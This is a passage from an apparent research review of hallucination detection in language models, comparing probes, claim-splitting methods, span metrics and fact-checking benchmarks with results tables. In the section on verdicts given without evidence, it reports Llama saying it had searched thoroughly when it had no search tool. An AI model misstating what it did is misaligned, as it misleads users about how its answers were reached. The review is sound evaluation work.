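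Cheang and colleagues separated errors by how much the model relied on the subject's name. They stopped information from the name reaching the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. An example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", where the model may be using a real connection between Obama and Chicago for the wrong fact. The table gives ROC-AUC for separating each kind of error from correct answers with Llama 3 8B:

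| Detector | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention weights | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. By this measure, the errors that are hardest to detect mostly concern well-known subjects. But the scores in the last column are probably too high for rare subjects. Most of the other errors concern obscure subjects and most correct answers concern popular ones, so a probe could score well by recognising which subjects are obscure.

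The method may also undercount associations among rare subjects. A name like Masahito Noto could suggest a country and a sport without changing the prediction enough to pass the threshold.

Ni and colleagues found that wrong answers can also favour famous names. When ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace for a basketball player, the median city it named had pages in 186 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 75 for the correct city. It often repeated the same cities, naming only about 13 different ones per 100 errors. The pattern was reversed for films, where the median director it wrongly named had pages in 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the correct director.

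A model's confidence may not show when it has wrongly favoured a famous name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether models chose obscure or famous options. Accuracy fell from 0.45 when they chose obscure options to 0.03 when they chose famous ones. The test probably used famous names as wrong options on purpose, which would make the fall larger than in ordinary use.

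### Invented medical codes

Rarity doesn't predict every kind of error. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Even when the researchers marked the phrases for the models, 14% to 19% of the assigned codes didn't exist in the catalogue's US edition.

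The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of invented codes was −0.039. The share was slightly higher for rarer concepts, but frequency explained only about 0.15% of the variation. This correlation measures straight-line relationships, so a few very common concepts could have hidden a stronger pattern among the rest.

They also measured frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries, which describe conditions in words rather than codes. A model has to learn the codes from other text, where the code for a common condition may be as scarce as the code for a rare one. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor measure of how often the fact the model needs, here the code, appeared in the model's training data.

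A detector can find every invented code, however rare the concept, by checking each code against the catalogue, but this check won't find real codes assigned to the wrong condition. When Born and colleagues made the models choose from five catalogue entries for each phrase, invented codes almost disappeared, but Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on the whole task fell from 0.61 to 0.23.

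## Claims taken from long answers

A long answer can mix true and false claims, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones to correct. A detector has to score smaller units, so a program must first split the text into claims. The program has to replace pronouns with names and add missing details, such as the country and year for "the population was 64.5 million". It can add the wrong details or leave them out. A detector's poor results on long answers may therefore come from errors in the splitting rather than from the detector itself.

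### Two ways to split one passage

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares methods of splitting text into claims, using a short passage about France. Its first sentence places the country in Europe, and the second gives the population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding the overseas departments.

VeriScore, a method that keeps each fact together with its conditions, produces two claims:

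1. France is in Europe.
2. In 2026, France without its overseas departments had 64.5 million people.

RefChecker, which reduces text to triples of subject, relation and object, produces four:

1. France is in Europe.
2. France has a population of 64.5 million.
3. The figure of 64.5 million dates from 2026.
4. The figure of 64.5 million leaves out the overseas departments.

The passage's factuality score is the share of its claims that are true. If only the year is wrong, the second of VeriScore's two claims is false and the passage scores 1/2. Only the third of RefChecker's four claims is false, so the same passage scores 3/4.

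If the year is right but the population figure is wrong, the VeriScore split still gives 1/2. Three of the four RefChecker claims contain the wrong figure, and a strict judge would reject all three, giving 1/4. A passage with one error can therefore score 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the split and on which detail is wrong.

TriQua checks a fact together with its conditions but scores them separately. If the judge marks the population figure as the error, only the main fact loses its point, so the passage scores 3/4 in both cases.

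The choice of method matters less when scoring a whole biography. Liu and colleagues compared the three methods with human judgements of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.08 on average, and the other two methods' scores by 0.085 to 0.10, depending on the language model that did the splitting and checking. All three ranked the biographies in much the same order as people did, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. However, the human scores were also based on splitting the text in one particular way, into atomic facts, which may favour methods that count small units.

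### Splitting too finely or too coarsely

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, measured how splitting a text into claims affects the final verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

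| Splitter | Claims per text | Single ChatGPT sentences | Long BingChat responses | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Their trained splitter | 8.1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The FActScore prompt split each ChatGPT sentence into about eleven claims, compared with 2.4 for the trained splitter. A sentence passed only if every claim passed, so each extra claim gave another chance to reject the sentence wrongly. Three raters, who did not know which method had produced each split, also found that the FActScore claims nearly always overlapped. Some were trivial, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date.

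DyDecomp, which decides for itself whether to split, has the opposite problem. On BingChat responses it accepted 94% of the supported ones but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search for a broad claim is less likely to turn up evidence against one wrong detail. DyDecomp also used different language models from the other methods, so the number of claims may not explain its whole deficit. (The paper's main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It reports 0.68 for DyDecomp on BingChat, but with a recall of 8% in one class, macro-F1 can't exceed 0.57. Balanced accuracy is the safer figure.)

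Performance on the BingChat responses was close to chance with every splitter. The trained splitter divided these responses into about 30 claims each. Better splitting evidently doesn't solve the problem of judging a whole long response. Length may not be the only cause, because the BingChat test also used Google results as evidence, while the test on ChatGPT sentences used Wikipedia.

A splitter can also fit its training data too closely. In one experiment, Magomere and colleagues rewarded the splitter only for correct output format and for helping the checker reach confident, correct verdicts. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on sentences like those in its training data, but fell from 0.69 to 0.65 on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to more varied questions. The splitter had learned to produce fewer, broader claims. Adding worked examples and a reward for well-formed claims recovered most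 of the loss.

Another option is to leave most sentences whole. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph of the entities in each sentence, linking two entities when the sentence states a fact involving both. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, a language model checks the complete sentence. Otherwise it checks the links one by one, and rewrites only the uncertain parts as new claims for a second search. To test this, the researchers traced 6,953 claims that people had extracted from long responses back to their source sentences, and kept 5,020 sentences. Among the sentences whose graphs are in one piece, 89% fall within the three-link limit and so would be checked whole.

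### Labelling entities in place

Obeso and colleagues avoid splitting by labelling entities in the original text, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. Each label applies to particular tokens, so a detector can raise a warning while the model is still writing. The drawback is that many errors lie in the relation between real things. For example, the statement that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 may be false even though the academy and the year are both real. In such cases the labelling model often marks a whole phrase. Half of the marked spans have at most five tokens, and 90% have at most thirteen.

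The texts come from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and from a set ten times larger that the researchers built. The new requests cover specialised topics, well-known people, research with citations and landmark US court cases. Each LongFact request asks for as many specific details as possible, which probably leads models to invent more than they would in ordinary use.

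Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations and discarded any span that did not match the original text word for word.

To check these labels, they had a person search the web independently for 50 spans, and that person agreed with 84% of the labels. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 rephrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling model found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The 175 it missed were all errors it had not marked at all; it gave the correct label to every planted error it marked. Relabelling 224 answers with the larger Claude Opus 4 changed the detectors' measured scores by only about 0.01, although two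 models from the same company may make similar mistakes.

A false entity that the labelling model fails to mark drops out of the test, because the researchers score only marked entities, but a true entity wrongly labelled as a hallucination stays in. Suppose 25 of 100 marked entities are false. The labelling model would wrongly flag about 12 of the 75 true ones, so about 12 of the 37 entities labelled as hallucinations would be true. If these mistakes were random, even a perfect detector would reach a ROC-AUC of only about 0.84.

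The best detector in the study scored 0.90 against such labels. This may be because the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the planted errors, or because more than a quarter of the entities were false. Alternatively, the detector may make some of the same mistakes as the labelling model. That model was instructed to choose "Insufficient Information" for obscure details it could not confirm, so a detector could score higher by flagging whatever is obscure. A larger set of human labels would help to distinguish between these explanations.

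### A score for every token

The detectors are probes that give each token i a probability pᵢ of belonging to a hallucinated entity. The simplest is a linear probe on a layer near the end of the model. The score of an entity s is the highest score among its tokens:

score(s) = max pᵢ, for tokens i in s

Taking the maximum token score suits errors that lie in one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last token may be wrong. If the token scores are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the maximum is 0.85, while the average is 0.26.

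Training uses the same idea. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (error on single tokens) + ω × (error on the highest score in each entity)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the probe learns from every token. Later it is trained to give at least one high score in each hallucinated entity and low scores throughout each supported one. In the first part of the loss, tokens inside marked entities count ten times as much as other tokens, because most tokens in a long answer are outside any entity.

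A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the model's layers. These improve detection but can change what the model writes. Penalising such changes during training largely prevented them. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained with a strong penalty still reached a ROC-AUC of 0.89, and the model's output hardly changed.

The table gives ROC-AUC on Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench is a set of medical questions that was not in the training data. TriviaQA has short answers.

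| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Both probes did as well on medical answers as on LongFact, so they did not depend on the training topics. However, they had the advantage of being trained and tested on labels from the same source. The TriviaQA scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

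The semantic entropy result comes from an adapted version of the method. The researchers cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings differed. But continuations can differ in meaning and still be true. After "She moved to", for example, one may name a city and another a university. The version that Farquhar and colleagues designed for long text uses specific questions about each claim, so it might have scored higher than 0.71.

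A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many errors. With a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities on Llama 3.3 70B and 68% on Llama 3.1 8B. In an answer with 40 entities, eight of them hallucinated, the 70B probe would catch about six and raise about three false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

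### Training on short answers and testing on long ones

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, which is a reason to test whether probes trained on short answers also work on long text. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using different amounts of training data. On long text, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 ROC-AUC below probes trained on long text, and more training data did not close the gap. Transfer in the other direction was better, with probes trained only on long text scoring within 0.05 of the short-answer probes on short answers.

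A probe may learn less from short answers. Each has one marked entity, always the answer to a question, while long text mixes true and false citations, dates and quantities. The labels may also explain part of the gap. Short answers were labelled using a known correct answer, but Claude labelled the long text for both training and testing, so a probe trained on long text could learn Claude's labelling habits. Those habits can't explain why the same probe also does well on short answers.

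The same weakness may have limited the probes in the nine-dataset suite, nearly all of which were trained on single facts from PopQA. UHead, which was trained on long text, had the best AC-WH score of the methods running on Llama 3.1 8B but did badly on the short claims in AC-PopQA.

Models were poor at detecting hallucinations in their own long answers. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from a model's earlier response and asked the model whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long text, with Llama 3.1 8B doing worse than the 70B model. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

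The verbalised check in the nine-dataset suite shows no such drop. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did about as well on the claims from long answers in AC-WH as on the short claims in AC-PopQA. One likely reason is that the suite presents each claim alone, worded to make sense without the rest of the answer. A sentence left in its original place may contain several facts and depend on earlier sentences. The two studies also used different prompts and texts, so this explanation needs to be tested directly by presenting the same facts both ways.

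### Early and late claims

If a model builds on its own mistakes, later claims should be wrong more often. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite three studies that found more errors towards the end of a text: Wang and Sennrich (2020) on machine translation, Spataru and colleagues (2024) on drift in generated text, and Belém and colleagues (2025) on summaries of several documents.

Their own analysis of AC-WH found no such trend. They grouped the answers by number of claims and scaled each claim's position to between 0 and 1 to compare answers of different lengths. Claims near the end were not false more often, and the detectors ranked them no less accurately. INTRA did better than the verbalised check at most positions in answers with up to six claims, but the verbalised check was ahead at several early and late positions in answers with seven to twelve.

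The difference from earlier research may be due to answer length. Even before filtering, AC-WH had only about six claims per answer, and too few answers had more than twelve claims to give a significant result at any position. Errors that build up only over several paragraphs would not show up in this dataset. The task may also matter, because a summary or translation has to stay faithful to a source text, and a model could lose track of that source even if its knowledge of the world is equally good throughout.

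Filtering could also have hidden a trend. Later sentences are more likely to refer back to earlier ones, so the filter for self-contained claims may have removed more claims from the end of each answer. The remaining late claims would then be an unusual sample.

### Length or connected facts

Long answers differ from short ones in both the number of facts they contain and how those facts depend on each other. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called LHD to test this. A language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article about each of 300 subjects, and the articles averaged 644 tokens. Human annotators labelled every sentence, with an agreement of 0.75 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

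The researchers also made two variants of PHD, an older set of short passages. One requires longer passages, and the other requires facts that depend on each other. This comes close to changing one factor at a time. The table gives F1 for finding hallucinated sentences:

| Method | PHD (111 tokens) | Longer PHD (587) | Connected PHD (226) | LHD (644) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRKG-HD | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.724 |
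| GCA | 0.686 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.668 | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.594 |
| RVQG | 0.642 | 0.562 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.570 | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.561 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.565 | 0.564 | 0.574 | 0.582 |

HRKG-HD, the researchers' own method, turns an article and five further samples into graphs of connected facts and looks for facts that differ between them. GCA also compares graphs, but with simpler facts. RVQG tries to reconstruct the question from the answer.

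Making the passages five times longer had little effect on most of these methods. Only RVQG lost more than 0.03 F1, and semantic entropy improved. F1 depends on the share of hallucinated sentences, which may differ between the sets, so small changes mean little. Still, length alone doesn't appear to make a sentence much harder to judge.

Whole passages are harder to confirm as free of hallucination than single sentences, because a passage counts as hallucinated if any sentence in it does. On LHD, HRKG-HD's F1 fell from 0.724 for sentences to 0.661 for passages.

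Li and colleagues measured how many steps in the graph separate each hallucinated fact from the facts that bear on it. In LHD, 60% of the hallucinations are at least three steps away, compared with 17% in PHD. On these distant cases, HRKG-HD had an F1 of 0.775, compared with 0.672 for GCA and 0.531 for semantic entropy. On hallucinations that depend on no other fact, the three methods were almost level, with HRKG-HD and GCA both at 0.620 and semantic entropy at 0.592.

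This is some evidence that comparing whole networks of facts helps. But the test may favour HRKG-HD, because the graphs that define a distant case are the same kind that HRKG-HD uses to find errors. The method also uses a neural network to pass information between the facts. Replacing it with a simpler one lowered F1 on passages from 0.661 to 0.482, which is hard to explain because the researchers had not trained either network.

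### Marking the exact words

A reader who wants to correct an answer needs to know which words are wrong. The entity scores of Obeso and colleagues don't fully test whether a probe can find those words, because the labels mark where each entity starts and ends, and the probe only has to score it. False alarms on words outside the marked entities don't count against the probe.

When a detector has to choose the boundaries itself, its score depends heavily on the metric. Suppose an annotator marks "at his residence in San Diego" as false and the detector marks only "San Diego". Four metrics give four results:

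- Exact match requires identical boundaries, so the score is 0.
- Intersection over union divides the shared characters by all the characters that either one marked, which gives 9/29, or 0.31.
- Character F1 combines a precision of 1 with a recall of 9/29, which gives 0.47.
- Span Coverage F1 accepts any marked span that lies inside an annotated one, so the score is 1.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, who propose Span Coverage F1, measured such differences on Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which about eleven people marked errors in each text. They took one person's marks as the prediction and combined everyone else's into the reference. The first column of scores covers 376 cases in which the prediction lay strictly inside the reference. The second shows what happens if a detector marks a single character in each annotated span:

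| Metric | Prediction inside the reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Intersection over union | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| Character F1 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When one set of human marks is nested inside another, the same marks can score anywhere from 0.032 to 1, depending on the metric. This nesting occurs in 22% of the pairs of differing annotations. Exact match penalises reasonable disagreement about boundaries, but Span Coverage F1 gives a perfect score to a detector that highlights one letter. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap.

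Scores also depend on how annotations are combined into a reference. Keeping only the characters that most of the other annotators had marked raised the average exact-match score over all the texts from 0.071 to 0.288, but lowered Span Coverage F1 from 0.750 to 0.410. Two papers could therefore rank the same detectors differently just because they combined their annotations differently.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested whether language models can find and locate planted errors. For their benchmark, HaluCheck, they changed details in passages from Wikipedia and question-answering datasets. One altered passage wrongly states that Samsung televisions run webOS instead of Tizen. A model must detect whether the passage contains a hallucination and, if so, identify and correct the wrong words. An answer of "uncertain" earns half a point.

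The table gives English results for five of the fourteen models. The third column, calculated from the first two, shows how often a model was right when it gave a definite verdict. For SpanF1, a language model decided whether the words the tested model named matched the planted error.

| Model | Accuracy | "Uncertain" answers | Accuracy of definite verdicts | SpanF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 0.73 |
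| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 15.6% | 66% | 0.25 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that locating errors is harder than detecting them, but the two measures have different scales. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy but a SpanF1 near zero, and a model that misses an error can't identify the wrong words either. Comparing the models is more informative. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini were equally good at identifying the wrong words, but GPT-5 Mini had lower overall accuracy because it answered "uncertain" more than half the time. When it did give a verdict, it was right more often than GPT-5.4.

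Explicit reasoning improved the scores of five Qwen3 models, and web search generally improved them more. The researchers also trained two of these models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered samples. Both then did better on new HaluCheck passages but worse on an English dataset from another source. The models had probably learned to recognise the kinds of change that HaluCheck's makers introduce, which is of limited use for finding the errors in other benchmarks.

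## Claims written by people, by templates and by language models

The source of a claim affects its wording, its subject and how it comes to be false. The nine-dataset suite includes claims that people made in public, sentences built from templates and statements written by language models. Detectors do much better on some of these kinds of claim than on others.

### What the claims look like

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) provides the suite's English claims written by people, 4,568 of them, taken from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. One claim is that the US politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay 75 million for hospice fraud. Annotators marked it as refuted because the company changed hands in 2004 and the lawsuit came only in 2013. The wording contains no obvious mistake, and refuting the claim requires two dates that it doesn't mention.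 Other claims are rumours, such as "5G causes COVID-19".

The annotators added missing context to claims such as "we have 21 million unemployed", and the researchers dropped predictions, opinions and claims that depend on images. Another annotator, who had not seen the fact-checking article, then judged each claim from the collected evidence. If the verdicts still differed after a second round, the researchers discarded the claim. When new annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some labels are disputable.

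Vazhentsev and colleagues used the part of AVeriTeC that runs from late August to the end of October 2020. They kept only supported and refuted claims, which leaves out claims that are technically true but misleading. Before the filter for self-contained wording, about 71% of the remaining claims are false, because journalists tend to check claims they suspect. The true claims are also limited to those that attracted a fact-checker's attention.

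The template sentences are much plainer. Cities covers only which country a city is in, Companies covers facts such as where firms have their headquarters, and CounterFact has sentences like "Johann von Rist works as a poet". Most of these facts rarely change, and each error is in a predictable place.

For Common Claims, GPT-3 wrote statements on various subjects and people labelled them true, false or neither. The suite uses a balanced set of the true and false statements. Model-written statements often sound like an encyclopedia, as in "Moby is an American singer-songwriter", which a model wrote when asked for facts about Moby. The model itself produces the errors in these statements, so no template determines where they occur.

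### The gap in scores

The table gives ROC-AUC on these five datasets:

| Method | AVeriTeC | Common Claims | CounterFact | Companies | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.930 | 0.990 |
| INTRA, Ministral 8B | 0.562 | 0.691 | 0.724 | 0.841 | 0.990 |
| INTRA, Phi-4-mini | 0.558 | 0.661 | 0.610 | 0.764 | 0.917 |
| Sequence probability, Llama | 0.674 | 0.650 | 0.701 | 0.749 | 0.958 |
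| Verbalised check, Llama | 0.629 | 0.743 | 0.754 | 0.895 | 0.986 |
| Verbalised check with search, Llama | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.890 | 0.984 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.767 | 0.803 | 0.908 | 0.923 | 0.995 |

With Llama, INTRA ranks a true and a false claim in the wrong order for 1 pair in 100 on Cities and 1 in 3 on AVeriTeC. Switching from Llama to Ministral leaves its Cities score unchanged but lowers its AVeriTeC score by 0.10. A good result on Cities is therefore a weak predictor of how a detector will do on public claims like those in AVeriTeC.

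AVeriTeC has only 349 claims in the suite, about 100 of them true, so a score of 0.667 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.73. The difference between INTRA and sequence probability on Llama is well within that margin. But on Ministral and Phi, sequence probability scores 0.650 and 0.640, each more than 0.08 above INTRA. On these human-written claims, sequence probability, the simplest untrained method, therefore did at least as well as INTRA, which was designed to generalise.

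It may succeed partly because it tends to score longer claims as more likely to be false. Perplexity, which corrects for length, reaches only 0.574, 0.553 and 0.550 on AVeriTeC with the three models. Attention Score, which is no better than guessing on average, scores between 0.594 and 0.596 on all three. This close agreement suggests that Attention Score measures a property of the text, perhaps length, rather than information stored in each model. But mean token entropy also averages over tokens, and it reaches 0.666 on Llama, so length can't be the whole explanation. Scoring the claims by word count alone would show how much length contributes.

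### Saturation and contamination

A dataset is saturated when so many methods score near the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the widely used template sets as largely saturated. That clearly fits Cities, where eight methods score above 0.95 in the Llama results, but not CounterFact, where the best method running on Llama scores 0.82 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.91. On Phi, INTRA scores only 0.61 on CounterFact.

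High scores may be due to contamination. The labelled sentences may have been in a language model's training data, or researchers may have kept adjusting their methods until they worked on these datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect both, mainly because the difference-of-means probe did so well on Cities, but the probe also scored well on other datasets with Phi, which weakens that argument.

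Another reason Cities is easy is that *The Geometry of Truth* deliberately uses facts that language models are very likely to know. On Cities, the correlation between a sentence's truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B gives it is 0.85. Sequence probability can therefore score highly without any training, even if the model has never seen the dataset.

The same paper includes negated versions of these sentences, where the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. A method that relies on probability would therefore tend to rank false sentences above true ones in this set. Its high score on Cities shows that it detects which names belong together, which is much easier than judging whether a statement is true.

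INTRA's layer tests are a small example of how template sets could mislead a designer. Using layers 15–17 instead of layers 8–24 raised its score on CounterFact from 0.774 to 0.828 but lowered it on AVeriTeC from 0.668 to 0.630. A designer who tuned INTRA on CounterFact would choose the narrower range and probably get a worse detector for public claims, though AVeriTeC is too small to make this certain.

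Testing detectors on new sentences would help to distinguish the explanations. If a detector did just as well on new templates about equally familiar facts, leaked test data would be an unlikely cause of its high scores.

### Why public claims are harder

On AVeriTeC, adding search results to the verbalised check raised its ROC-AUC by 0.12 on Llama, 0.14 on Ministral and 0.19 on Phi. On the template sets and Common Claims, search changed scores by no more than about 0.01. Missing information therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty with public claims.

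For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited their annotators to documents published before the claim and did not let them use the fact-checking article itself as evidence. About 6% of the answers in the development set still came from fact-checking sites, often because another organisation had checked the claim earlier. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe no such limit on the Google searches for their suite. A search for a claim from 2020 could return an article that gives the verdict, so some of the improvement may come from finding published fact-checks, which would not exist for a newly made claim.

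*ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a similar gap on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, which have four possible labels. GPT-4o was 53.2% accurate without evidence and 72.4% accurate as part of a system that gave it access to a store of web articles. Always answering "refuted" would be 61.0% accurate, which is better than GPT-4o without evidence.

The claims are from 2020, while Ministral 8B dates from October 2024 and Llama 3.1 from the same year, so events after the models' training can't explain these results. The models may have learned from articles that checked these claims. But news stories are often short-lived, and a model may have seen little about a dispute that lasted a week.

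Missing context is another possible cause. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. The reasoning behind it is that making the vaccines requires a chemical from sharks, and evidence against the claim is hard to find without knowing that reasoning. AVeriTeC records who made each claim, when and where, but the suite's detectors received only the claim. Adding these details to the prompt would be an easy way to test how much they matter.

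Authorship alone is a weaker explanation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.767 on AVeriTeC, where people wrote the claims, and 0.803 on Common Claims, where a language model wrote them, so the model-written claims were nearly as hard for it. However, *The Geometry of Truth* describes Common Claims, Companies and CounterFact as containing some ambiguous or malformed statements, which could lower scores on those datasets. How fact-checkers select claims probably matters too. A true claim that they chose to check is likely to be surprising, which makes it harder to tell from a false one than a random fact about a city is.

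Researchers could isolate the effect of authorship by having a language model restate each AVeriTeC claim in plain encyclopedic prose and checking that the facts stay the same. Any change in a detector's score would then come from the wording.

### When the model gives no verdict

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the 500 development claims without evidence. For each claim, the model wrote three questions, answered them from its own knowledge and chose a label. The table compares its labels with those of a system that used the same model with retrieved evidence, and with the human labels:

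| Label | Llama alone | Llama with evidence | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 133 | 334 | 305 |
| Supported | 99 | 142 | 122 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 | 35 |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 33 | 12 | 38 |

Llama alone chose "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims. One of these claims is that the actor Sean Connery refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. Llama answered that a thorough search had found no credible source, although it had no search tool. It chose "not enough evidence" even though its explanation suggested that the claim was false.

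The verdicts that Llama did give were only moderately reliable. The system with evidence agreed with 108 of Llama's 133 "refuted" labels, but with only 38 of its 99 "supported" labels. Chance alone would produce about 89 and 28 agreements, because the system with evidence labelled two thirds of all claims "refuted". That system also makes mistakes, so its agreement with Llama is only a rough guide to Llama's accuracy.

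Models differ in how often they decline to give a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave no verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims. The verbalised check in the nine-dataset suite avoids this difference by asking for TRUE or FALSE, but the model then has to guess on claims it would otherwise leave open. A "not enough evidence" label could be more useful, because a system could send claims with that label to a slower check with search.

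Public claims can also trigger a model's safety training. When Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama to write passages supporting each claim, it refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, including the one about 5G. It refused for only two when they asked for passages refuting the claims. A detector that compares arguments for and against a claim could therefore wrongly count a refusal on a sensitive topic as evidence that the claim is false.

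### Natural and inserted errors

Belikova and Rykov sort hallucination datasets into three classes by how their errors arose, which they call provenance:

- **Natural:** a model makes the errors while doing its intended task, as in RAGTruth.
- **Semi-natural:** the model makes the errors itself, but under conditions chosen to provoke them. For PsiloQA, researchers withheld the text that a model needed to answer the questions.
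- **Synthetic:** researchers create the errors directly, for example by changing a fact in a correct passage.

Synthetic errors save labelling work because their labels are known in advance, and researchers can choose how many of each kind to include. But a detector may learn patterns specific to how the errors were inserted. In experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues, a probe trained on natural errors in news summaries did very badly on inserted ones. The reverse test matters more in practice, because a detector that could be trained on inserted errors and still find natural ones would save a great deal of labelling.

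Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluPeer* with peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They counted a statement in a review as an error if the reviewed paper contradicted or did not support it, so the test measures faithfulness. A language model rewrote sentences in real reviews to insert many kinds of error, such as wrong numbers and exaggerated results. A second step discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning.

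For the main test of transfer, the researchers trained detectors on altered reviews from one conference, ICLR 2024. Two experts then read 1,161 unaltered reviews from another, NeurIPS 2024, without seeing any detector's output, and found real errors in 20 of them. The table shows how the detectors did on these reviews:

| Detector | Reviews with errors found (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Correct flags |
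|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained Qwen3 32B found all 20 reviews that contained errors, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. This is evidence of transfer, but the untrained model had already found 19, so training helped mostly by reducing false alarms. With only 20 cases, the trained model's detection rate in a larger sample could plausibly be as low as 83%.

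The detector also had a higher false-positive rate on the real sample (22%) than on the synthetic test with altered NeurIPS reviews, where its precision and recall imply a rate of about 13%. Lin and colleagues chose reviews for the synthetic test that agreed with the editors' summaries, which may have made the reviews easier to judge.

The trained detector would reduce 1,161 reviews to 272 for a person to read, but 252 of those would be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three of the reviews with errors but raised only three false alarms, without any training on HalluPeer. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector as a first filter and having a person or a stronger model make the final decision.

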